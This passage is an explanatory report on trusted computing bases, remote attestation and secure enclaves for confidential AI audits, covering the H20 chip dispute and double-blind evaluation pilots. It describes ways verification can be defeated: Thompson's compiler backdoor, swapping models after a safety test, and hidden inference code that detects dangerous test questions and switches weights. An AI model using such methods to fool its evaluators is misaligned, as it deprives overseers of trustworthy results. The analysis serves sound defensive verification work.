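# Trusted computing bases and mutual trust between AI developers, verifiers and third-party auditors

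## What is a trusted computing base, and what do the parties to an AI audit need from it?

A trusted computing base (TCB, or "base") is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a stated security property of a computer system to hold. If the property is that nobody without clearance can read a certain file, the base includes the processor, the part of the operating system that checks permissions, and whatever protects the list of permissions from tampering. It does not include the word processor, which can crash or carry malicious code without exposing the file, as long as the base works correctly.

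The idea comes from US military computing in the 1970s. It matters for AI because companies and governments want to check claims about AI systems that they cannot freely inspect. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its current public model is the same one that passed a safety test in the spring. The regulator cannot take a copy and compare, because the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The regulator therefore has to rely on a machine to compare the two models.

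The regulator's worry is plausible. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that organisations fairly often claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another. States face much the same problem with each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verification of AI rules into subgoals, including confirming that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that evaluation results are valid. Both must be done while keeping models, data and code confidential.

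### Where the term comes from

Early shared computers put users with different security clearances on one machine. In October 1972, James P. Anderson's consultancy proposed a "reference monitor" to the US Air Force, an abstract component that checks every attempt by a program to access data against a list of permitted kinds of access. Anderson's report required any implementation to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

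*Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), written at the research corporation MITRE, used the new term for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms taken together. The definition that lasted comes from the Orange Book, a standard for evaluating computer systems first published in August 1983 (US Department of Defense, 1985). It defines the base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. The same machine may therefore have a different base for each policy. According to the definition, enforcement depends both on the mechanisms inside the base and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. In an AI audit, for example, a machine that works perfectly will still approve the wrong model if it compares the deployed model with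 the wrong reference file.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) emphasizes what a good design keeps out of the trusted computing base. Security depends on a small amount of hardware and software, while a much larger amount can misbehave without compromising security. In the paper's example, anyone can fetch a digitally signed message from an untrusted server over an untrusted network and still know who signed it, because only the signature check and the keys belong to the base. The paper adds that components outside the base can still do some damage. In a "fail-secure" system, a broken component may cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but never to grant access it should have refused. Similarly, a developer's faulty network switch might stop an audit from finishing, but in a well-designed audit it could not turn a fail into a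 pass.

A component is trusted if its failure would break the property, whether or not anyone has good grounds for relying on it. It is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) RFC 9334, January 2023) describes trust as a choice one makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice. A chip that the property depends on is trusted even if an undiscovered flaw makes it untrustworthy, and it stays trusted until somebody redesigns the system to work without it.

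### Why the base should be small, and why reading the source code is not enough

The Department of Defense warned that as the code in a trusted computing base grows, it becomes harder to be confident that the base enforces its policy under all circumstances. The problem is worst when designers add security to a finished system, because the base then spreads over most of the system and evaluators can do little except test it. No test of something as complex as a computer is exhaustive, so a later attack may still succeed. The department's Orange Book put systems secured this way in its lower evaluation classes.

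A small base that is designed in from the start can be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification. Nibaldi described the proof as three linked steps. The first shows that a formal description of the base's behaviour upholds a mathematical model of the policy, the second that the base's program matches the description, and the third that the machine code matches the program.

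Engineers carried out proofs of this kind, mostly on security kernels, which are the parts of operating systems that implement the reference monitor. According to *Analysis of a kernel verification*, Honeywell's SCOMP was the first commercially available operating system to undergo formal verification. It was also the first system to earn an A1 rating, the highest class defined in the Orange Book. But *Trusted software verification*, a case study of the same machine, notes that most research had focused on kernels and that much less was known about the trusted software around them.

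*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) had already raised concerns about that surrounding software, using the example of a program that queues files for a printer. The program has to read files at every level of classification and delete them after printing. Standard military policy forbids a highly classified program from altering less classified files, since it could leak secrets that way. Designers therefore exempt the print program from the rule, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. A guarantee then requires verifying the kernel and all the exempted programs in combination, and the theory of the time did not explain how to do so: "we do not know what it is that we have to prove!" *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) added that kernels themselves tended to be large, complex and unstructured.

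Rushby's remedy was to split a system into separate boxes joined by a few known wires, so that most boxes don't need to be trusted. A "separation kernel" can then imitate the boxes on a single processor. One of the 1981 examples is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. The software on the computer's side is too big to verify, and it could leak the user's data through the unencrypted line it needs for packet headers. Rushby puts a small "censor" on that line to check that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header. The censor reduces the leak to an acceptable rate but does not eliminate it, and it is the only part besides the encryption hardware that has to work correctly. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that rival parties jointly vet a device tapping the network between AI chips, and leave the far more complicated chips unvetted.

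Even a small trusted computing base can contain an attack that doesn't appear in its source code, the text that programmers write. A machine executes binary instructions, which another program, the compiler, produces from that text. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to hide an attack in this step. Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a back door, a password known to the attacker that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, the attacker can delete the malicious lines from the source. The installed compiler will still produce an infected compiler from the clean source, and that compiler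 will still insert the back door into the login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level scrutiny protects a user from untrusted code. The same attack works in any program that handles other programs, down to processor microcode, and it is harder to find at lower levels. Nibaldi's third link, the proof about machine code, would rule out the compiler attack, but the proof holds only if the processor executes instructions as documented. Checking therefore has to stop at some component that people assume is sound, and the later checks rest on that assumption. This component is called the root of trust.

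For the regulator this means that reading the developer's code, however carefully, says little about what the developer's servers are running.

### Attestation

Attestation addresses that gap by having a device sign a statement about which code and configuration it is running. Birkholz and colleagues define three main roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to make a decision. In the running example, the developer's server is the attester and the regulator is the relying party. In audits and arms control, however, "verifier" ordinarily means the party that wants to know the truth, which here is the regulator. From here on, "verifier" has that ordinary meaning, and "appraiser" means the service that appraises evidence. The regulator might run the appraiser itself or have someone else run it.

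The procedure has five steps.

1. **Measurement.** While the server starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file; changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and finding two files that share one is infeasible. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel can go on to measure the program that serves the model. No layer may be able to rewrite the record about itself.
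2. **Nonce.** The appraiser sends an unpredictable number, and the server has to include it in its report. This stops the developer from presenting last month's report as today's.
3. **Signature.** Protected hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, with a private key that the rest of the machine cannot read.
4. **Certificate chain.** The appraiser checks the signature and then checks that the key belongs to a genuine device, by following certificates up to one from the manufacturer. On AMD's server processors, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain, the signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets when it makes the chip.
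5. **Comparison.** The appraiser looks up the measurement in a list of reference values, the hashes of software that it has reason to accept.

In symbols, the server returns a measurement m, a nonce n and a signature σ = Sign(sk, m ‖ n), where sk is the private key and ‖ joins two strings. The appraiser accepts if σ is valid under a public key that the manufacturer has certified, n is the nonce it sent, and m is in its set of reference values R.

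Each condition depends on something outside the mathematics. Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a "root of trust". Anyone who copies signing keys in the factory can forge reports. The nonce proves only that the report was signed recently, and the measurement may date from a start-up weeks earlier. Somebody also has to examine a piece of software and establish that its binary belongs in the set R, which brings back Thompson's problem in full. The file format for reference values was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

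A passing report also doesn't show that the software behaves as it should. The hardware will measure and sign software with a back door like any other, because a measurement conveys "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI models that help to score research proposals. Attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules processed an unaltered proposal, but not that the score was good.

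### Trusted execution environments and commitments

Most proposals for AI audits combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine. It encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the operator's controlling software, never holds, and it detects tampering. The trusted computing base therefore no longer includes the operator's software, other customers or most of the operator's staff. It still includes AMD's chip design, firmware and key management, the code running inside the TEE, and whoever has physical possession of the hardware, since they can attack the chip directly. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.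 SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to data x, a party picks a long random number r and publishes c = H(r ‖ x), where H is a hash function. Others learn nothing useful about x from c, and the random number prevents them from testing guesses. Later the party reveals x and r, and anyone can recompute c to check that it matches. The party cannot change x after publishing c, because nobody can feasibly find a different x that gives the same c. Bicakci uses plain hashes for a similar purpose, recording one of the applicant's original file and another of the cleaned-up text that the model reads, so that an auditor can later detect a substitution. A commitment shows only that data has not changed, so attestation is needed to show that a particular machine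 used the data.

### What the developer, the regulator and the auditor each need

With these parts, the running example can work roughly as follows. The developer is the prover, the party that makes the claim, and the regulator is the verifier. An outside auditor, allied with neither, has written the safety test. The developer commits to the weights and the auditor commits to the test. Both send their material, encrypted, to a TEE running a testing program that each has examined. The hardware then signs a report containing the two commitments, the program's measurement and the score. Months later, the developer's production servers also attest. A launch measurement covers only the initial software, so the serving program must also recompute the commitment from the weights it has loaded and include it in what the hardware signs. If this commitment matches the one in the test report, the deployed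 model is the one that passed.

The developer needs to protect the secrecy of its weights and its users' data, which pass through the same production servers that have to attest. Attestation can help protect the weights. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the receiving device has passed attestation. The model's owner is the relying party in that exchange, and a developer can likewise withhold its weights until the testing machine has proved what it is running. The attestation evidence is also sensitive, because an attacker could use a report of outdated firmware to find a weakness. The developer also wants the test to be accurate, since a faulty one could fail a safe model.

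The regulator needs to know that the score is true, that it came from the committed model, and that the same model is now in service. It doesn't need the weights and may prefer never to hold them. A developer under cost pressure might swap in a cheaper version after the test, or keep training the model that passed.

The auditor needs its test to stay secret and to run unaltered. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model to answer them, so the test then measures preparation more than safety. Bicakci gives the same reason for hiding scoring rules from grant applicants, who would otherwise write for the model rather than for scientific merit. The test must also run unaltered because a secret test is still useless if the developer's machine can skip the hard questions or change the grading. Since the auditor cannot see the weights, it also relies on the trusted computing base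 to confirm that the model tested is the one the developer committed to.

A trusted computing base is defined for a particular property, so the two parties' needs depend on different parts of the same machine. The developer's secrecy depends on everything that could carry data out, including covert channels, which are paths never meant to carry information. The timing of messages is one such channel, and it could leak the weights without affecting the scores. The regulator's answer depends on everything that could alter the score or the report, including the grading code, where an error could falsify the result without leaking the weights. A stolen signing key would harm both parties, because its holder could send the regulator false reports and could also pose as a genuine TEE and ask the developer for the key to the weights.

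## What does it mean for one party to trust a base and another not to?

The regulator and the developer in the running example can agree on every hash and signature and still disagree about whether to trust the machine that produced them. A complete claim that a machine is "trusted" specifies who relies on which device, for which property, and against which adversary. For example, a developer might rely on its own servers to protect its model's weights from a competitor but not from a foreign intelligence service.

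A base is unilaterally trusted when only one party is willing to rely on it, usually because that party built it or controlled its supply. It is mutually trusted when both the prover and the verifier are willing to rely on it for the property each cares about. For example, the prover may be a developer who needs secrecy, and the verifier a regulator who needs accurate reports.

Suppose the regulator wants a monitor inside the developer's data centre, a device that tracks which model the servers run and sends regular reports. Either side could build it. The table shows who would have grounds to rely on it in each case.

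| Who relies | For which property | Against whom | On a regulator-built monitor? | On a developer-built monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | True reports of which model is running | Developer | Yes | No |
| Developer | Secrecy of weights and user data | Regulator | No | Yes |
| Developer | No false accusations | Regulator | No | Yes |
| Auditor | Secrecy of the test questions, if they pass through the monitor | Developer | Yes, if it trusts the regulator | No |

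A regulator-built monitor has to see confidential traffic, and it could secretly transmit some of it through the timing of its reports. It could also falsely report that the developer had swapped models. A developer-built monitor removes both risks for the developer, but it could keep reporting the approved model's hash whatever the servers were running. A "yes" in the table means only that the builder has no reason to suspect sabotage by the other side. The regulator's engineers can still make a mistake that lets the developer cheat.

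*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative verification, in which the prover takes part. Unilateral methods can reveal how much a rival is investing in chips and power supply, but they do not reliably show what the chips are computing. Checking compliance with rules about computation therefore requires the prover's cooperation, and usually a device close to its hardware. Under some agreements, each state must both prove its own compliance and check the other's, so a government that insists on building the monitors it sends abroad should expect its rival to insist on the same.

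### Where unilateral trust comes from

A party that designs its own monitor knows what every part is for, and can leave out anything that would make an attack easier, such as a radio. But the factory that makes the monitor could still change the design. Even Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture the processors it designs.

Owning the factory closes that gap, but it is slow and expensive. For example, a network monitor needs signal processors to turn light into bits, as Cankaya (2026) discusses in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Securing the supply chain for such a part takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust the result.

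Inspection is cheaper and works well on simple objects. An optical splitter, which copies the traffic on a fibre, can be little more than two fused strands of glass, and Cankaya expects both sides to be able to check one. An Nvidia H100, by contrast, has 80 billion transistors, and some hidden changes to silicon are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

The last source of trust is legal power over the supplier. A government can order a company in its jurisdiction to hand over designs, and can prosecute managers who lie about them. The same power gives people abroad a reason to distrust the company, because the government could also order it to add something to the designs and keep quiet about it.

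### Why one party's evidence does not convince the others

All four sources depend on things that the relying party knows or controls and that outsiders cannot easily check. Suppose the regulator's monitor reports that the developer has swapped its model. The regulator knows who designed and assembled the monitor and who had access to its signing key, but a court or another member of a treaty has only the signed report.

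The signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the report. If the regulator's engineers installed the key, they may have kept a copy, so an outsider can't tell a real detection from an invented one.

Suppose the verifier and an onlooker both start out 10% sure that the prover is cheating. The monitor catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of honest cases. If the verifier, who knows the monitor is sound, sees an alarm, it should be 99% sure of cheating. The onlooker thinks there is a 30% chance that the verifier would announce an alarm whatever the monitor showed, so after an announced alarm it should be only about 26% sure. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 27%, because it would not resolve the onlooker's doubt about the verifier's honesty.

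The accused prover, by contrast, may already know the truth. An honest developer will conclude that the monitor is broken or that the regulator is lying, and a guilty one can publicly claim the same. A government accused over the conduct of one of its companies may not know whether the accusation is true, and it can see into the verifier's monitor no better than anyone else.

Non-transferable evidence is enough for a verifier that can act alone. A state can leave a treaty based on its own monitor's report, and some regulators can suspend a licence, at least until the developer appeals. Such evidence is not enough when the response depends on sanctions by other countries or on a judge. A developer likewise cannot disprove an accusation to others with a clean record from its own monitor, which is one reason to bring in an outside party to settle disputes.

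### How strict the parties have to be

Cankaya's proposal is meant for an arms-control-style agreement between rival states. It assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and that the verifier is a rival government working with all of its own companies to steal weights, code and training data. It also assumes that both sides have the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world.

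Under those assumptions, a party should never rely on a chip fabricated or assembled abroad, even after inspecting it. Nor should it rely on foreign software unless it can formally verify it. Cankaya still wants inspections because they can establish who made a device, whether its seals are intact and whether simple optical parts are what they appear to be.

Read literally, this rule would stop both the US government and China from relying on an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan. Cankaya asserts it on the basis of research experience and conversations with security experts, in a working draft that asks readers for corrections. Harack and colleagues also start from pessimistic assumptions, including treaties that cover military and intelligence uses of AI, but they think rivals could build a data centre that both sides verify, given a few years of serious effort. Cankaya and Harack's group therefore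 disagree about whether enemies could share a base, but agree that it is dangerous to simply accept one from the other side.

A company and an auditor in the same country usually have much less to guard against. Neither is likely to be able to alter a chip during manufacture, so both can buy from a supplier that has no stake in the outcome. The same courts can enforce a confidentiality agreement against the auditor and a fine against the company. The auditor mostly has to worry that the company wants to save money or avoid embarrassment, while the company mostly has to worry that one of the auditor's employees is careless or dishonest.

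Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries for this reason. The same mechanism can be adequate against one and nearly useless against another. The H100 already contains counters that track how many operations it performs, which Ansari considers a reasonable near-term tool for domestic regulation when cloud providers cooperate. But the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, so of the metering designs Ansari compares, they are the weakest against an operator determined to falsify their readings. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

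Even against states, Ansari proposes only that tampering with hardware should leave evidence, rather than be impossible, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. This standard is sensible only if the cheater cares about the evidence.

### Adversaries who do not want to be caught

Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary. In Cankaya's summary of *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, cheating is deterred when the probability of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. In symbols, the condition is

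p × L > G,

where p is the probability of detection, L the penalty and G the gain.

Suppose a developer would save $20 million by swapping in a cheaper model after the safety test, and would lose $500 million in fines and business if exposed. Cheating stops paying once the chance of exposure passes 20/500, or 4%. The auditor can exceed that chance with little checking. If the swap affects 100 batches of requests, and the auditor reruns each batch with a probability of one in a thousand, its chance of rerunning at least one bad batch is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The expected penalty is then about $48 million, well above the $20 million gain. This assumes that the developer committed to its records before learning which ones the auditor would pick, and that rerunning a bad batch always exposes the swap.

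The model makes defence much easier. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, who can try as often as it likes, a covert one has to avoid detection every time, so a defender can combine several imperfect checks until the risk of being caught is too high for the attacker to accept. The model also applies to the verifier, since a regulator caught stealing weights through its monitor would probably lose its access. However, Cankaya notes that attackers can rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that worked reliably.

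A bigger difficulty is working out why a hash fails to match. The cause could be fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. If the developer in the example can pass off three out of four detections as malfunctions, the effective probability falls to 2.4% and the expected penalty to $12 million, so cheating is profitable again. Cankaya expects a treaty system to screen millions of workloads a day, so treating every mismatch as fraud would produce false accusations daily even at an error rate of one in a million. The draft therefore calls for testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and for agreed steps for investigating mismatches that those faults don't explain.

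I would expect deterrence to be weakest where the stakes are highest.

A fine can be set higher than the money a party saves by cheating, but no penalty may be large enough to deter a state that expects a decisive military lead from a secret training run. Penalties may also fail to deter the theft of model weights, because the thief keeps the weights after being exposed. A government that has already decided to leave an agreement has little reason to hide what it is doing.

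### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

The United States and China have been arguing since 2025 about who can rely on Nvidia's H20, and for what. The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers under US export controls. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

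The regulator's statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), gave two main grounds for the summons. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. These grounds show that Nvidia might be able to build a backdoor and that the US government might want it to, which is the worry about a government's legal power over a supplier. Neither shows that the H20 contained one. Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the meeting as early-stage supervision, not a formal investigation.

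Nvidia denied the allegation. In a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a secret control in a chip would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that customers run knowingly. Nvidia gave good reasons not to build a backdoor, but it could not prove to Beijing that it hadn't built one, because the denial came from the supplier under suspicion. A clean report from a developer-built monitor has the same problem.

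By 12 August, Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of firms from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. That fits the four-part description of trust, because a ministry has more to fear from American intelligence than an online shop does, even if both use the same chip.

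The regulator does not appear to have published any finding since. Washington still allows sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese firms, but Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The company gave no reason. Beijing has also been holding chips back. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

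TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) cites security concerns as one reason for the delays in May, but China also wants its companies to buy domestic processors. Its import limits are therefore weak evidence about what is in the chips. The US licence terms require third-party testing of performance and security before export, but this is unlikely to reassure China much because the testing takes place in the United States.

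The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling and would require a way to establish where exported AI chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) lists site inspections, sworn company statements and location signals from the chip as acceptable methods, with signals the hardest to evade. In March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

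The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Nvidia has meanwhile moved some way towards tracking. On 30 November it said that it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to show US auditors which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool also uses cryptographic attestation on the two newest chip generations, but not on the Hopper generation,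 which includes the H20. Because the program is visible and the customer installs it, its existence doesn't support the Chinese allegation of a secret backdoor. For the affected providers, though, the software is no longer optional, as it was when Nvidia defended it in 2025.

Location checks divide the parties in the same way as the regulator-built monitor. American officials would rely on them to show where a chip really is, even if smugglers or dishonest buyers try to hide it. A Chinese owner would see them as a channel out of its data centre that serves a rival government. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would come much closer to the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator asked about.

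## Can a developer and an auditor both rely on a commercial secure chip?

If a developer and an auditor each distrust equipment built by the other, they can buy a processor from a company neither controls, such as AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Both then trust the chip vendor, which sells the same product to thousands of customers, gains little from the outcome of any one audit, and would lose a lot of business if it helped one customer steal from another.

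*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a customer runs a program in a trusted execution environment (an "enclave") on a rented machine, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the customer's data or fake the results. Some of the chip's firmware is closed source, so users have to take it on trust. But every buyer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't give one victim a doctored version.

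This argument covers a single customer who distrusts the cloud company. In an audit, two customers put secrets into the same enclave and need protection from each other as well. The software inside the enclave has to provide that protection, so both customers must accept that software before they send anything.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked out such an arrangement in detail at the University of Cambridge. It has six steps.

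1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test. It consists of audit code, which puts questions to the model and grades the answers, and a dataset of questions. The developer sees neither.
2. A fresh enclave starts from a public software image and generates a pair of keys. The hardware signs a report containing the image's measurement and the public key. The private key stays inside the enclave, so only that software can read what others encrypt with the public key.
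3. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model's weights and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the audit code and the questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps both sides' code away from the enclave's own software.
5. A single aggregate result leaves the enclave. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to a hash of the model and a hash of the test. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
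6. Anyone can check the signature against the vendor's public key. They can also rebuild the software image from its published scripts and compare measurements.

In symbols, the published statement is

A = Sign(sk, m ‖ H(M) ‖ H(T) ‖ R),

where sk is the hardware's signing key, m the measurement of the enclave's software, M the model, T the test and R the result. The paper's pseudocode leaves R out of the signed data, although its text includes it. An implementation should follow the text, because otherwise somebody could publish a genuine signature next to a better score.

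The developer never reads the audit code, so it has to rely on the enclave to limit what that code can send out. A score can reveal very little about the model. A whole-number percentage carries less than 7 bits of information, while the weights of the model in the Cambridge experiment took up about 32 billion bits.

That model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. At the time, these enclaves worked only with ordinary processors and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave,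 once on the same number of processor cores and once on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor (GPU) with less compressed weights.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
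| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for cores outside an enclave. The enclave itself cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and ran about 110 times slower.

Most of that penalty comes from running without a GPU, and the figure is out of date because Nvidia's H100 can now run as part of an enclave. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for the H100.

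Amazon's role in the prototype is harder to fix with better hardware. Amazon designs the secure hardware, signs the attestations and runs the data centre, so an attack would not require two companies to collude. Schnabl and colleagues say their protocol also suits Intel's and AMD's chips, and that the parties could run one audit on several vendors' enclaves and each choose which attestation to believe. Using several vendors would help the regulator, since a forged score from one vendor's chip would disagree with the others, but it would increase the risk to the developer, whose weights would leak if any one of the chips were broken.

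### Trials between real organisations

The Cambridge team filled every role in its own experiment. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports an earlier trial between separate organisations, in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran that trial with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI developer Anthropic.

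Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, in place of its own model. The institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of a confidential test. Each also published a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code, which staff at both organisations read and signed before it could run. The code ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined an H100 with an AMD processor. Staff could also check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and Nvidia. The enclave sent the results only to the researcher and then shut down.

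The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, and all but 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was people's time rather than machine time. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out, but it revealed little about security. Both assets were public, so nobody had a reason to attack, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) acknowledges that the trial fell short of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

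Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, with prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The enclave for the AILuminate test was a single H100 with an Intel processor on Google's cloud. The technical report gives findings about the procedure but no scores.

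Both sides could read all the code in the 2024 trial, but a developer's inference code, which runs the model, normally contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may as well. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, but nothing that can open a network connection, so the hidden code couldn't send the evaluator's prompts anywhere. It could still distort the test, for instance by using arithmetic alone to recognise dangerous questions and switch to a safer set of weights.

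Google's inference code depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. Some of the code therefore ran without inspection or an approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not reproduce Google's builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. A Google service both signed and verified the attestation.

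*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts. That is correct if the uninspected code sent nothing out and Google's attestation service reported accurately, but the evaluators had to trust Google on both points, and Google was the company they were hiding the prompts from. The pilot is much more convincing as protection against accidental leaks. When an evaluator uses a developer's ordinary interface, the prompts arrive in readable form and can end up in training data by accident. In the enclave, someone at Google would have had to build a leak deliberately.

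NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Vouching for code that the verifier may not read

A measurement is useful only if someone has examined the source code and can connect that code to the measured binary. This is hard when the software is secret, as Google's uninspected code shows.

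One way to link source code to a binary is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary. Many projects don't compile this predictably, because compilers insert timestamps and tools write files in varying order. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an alternative, a system from the company Confidential.ai that compiles the software inside an enclave. Kettle records hashes of the source code, every outside library, the compiler and the finished binary in one document, and the hardware signs a hash of that document. A verifier can then confirm which source the binary came from without compiling anything. If the source is secret, its owner can first check the enclave's attestation and then send the code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

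Kettle's own enclave image is reproducible, so a verifier doesn't have to take the company's word for what the build machine runs. But the builder and the project's code currently share one virtual machine, and the sandbox that would separate them is only planned. A malicious build script can therefore interfere with the record more easily than it should. Kettle also doesn't prevent Thompson's compiler attack, since it would record the hash of an infected compiler and sign the infected result.

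Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, a separate proposal despite the nearly identical name, adds a second enclave that examines the secret source code. The examination might be a search for known security flaws, a mathematical proof or a review by an AI model. Let S be the source code and C the build settings. The two enclaves issue signed certificates:
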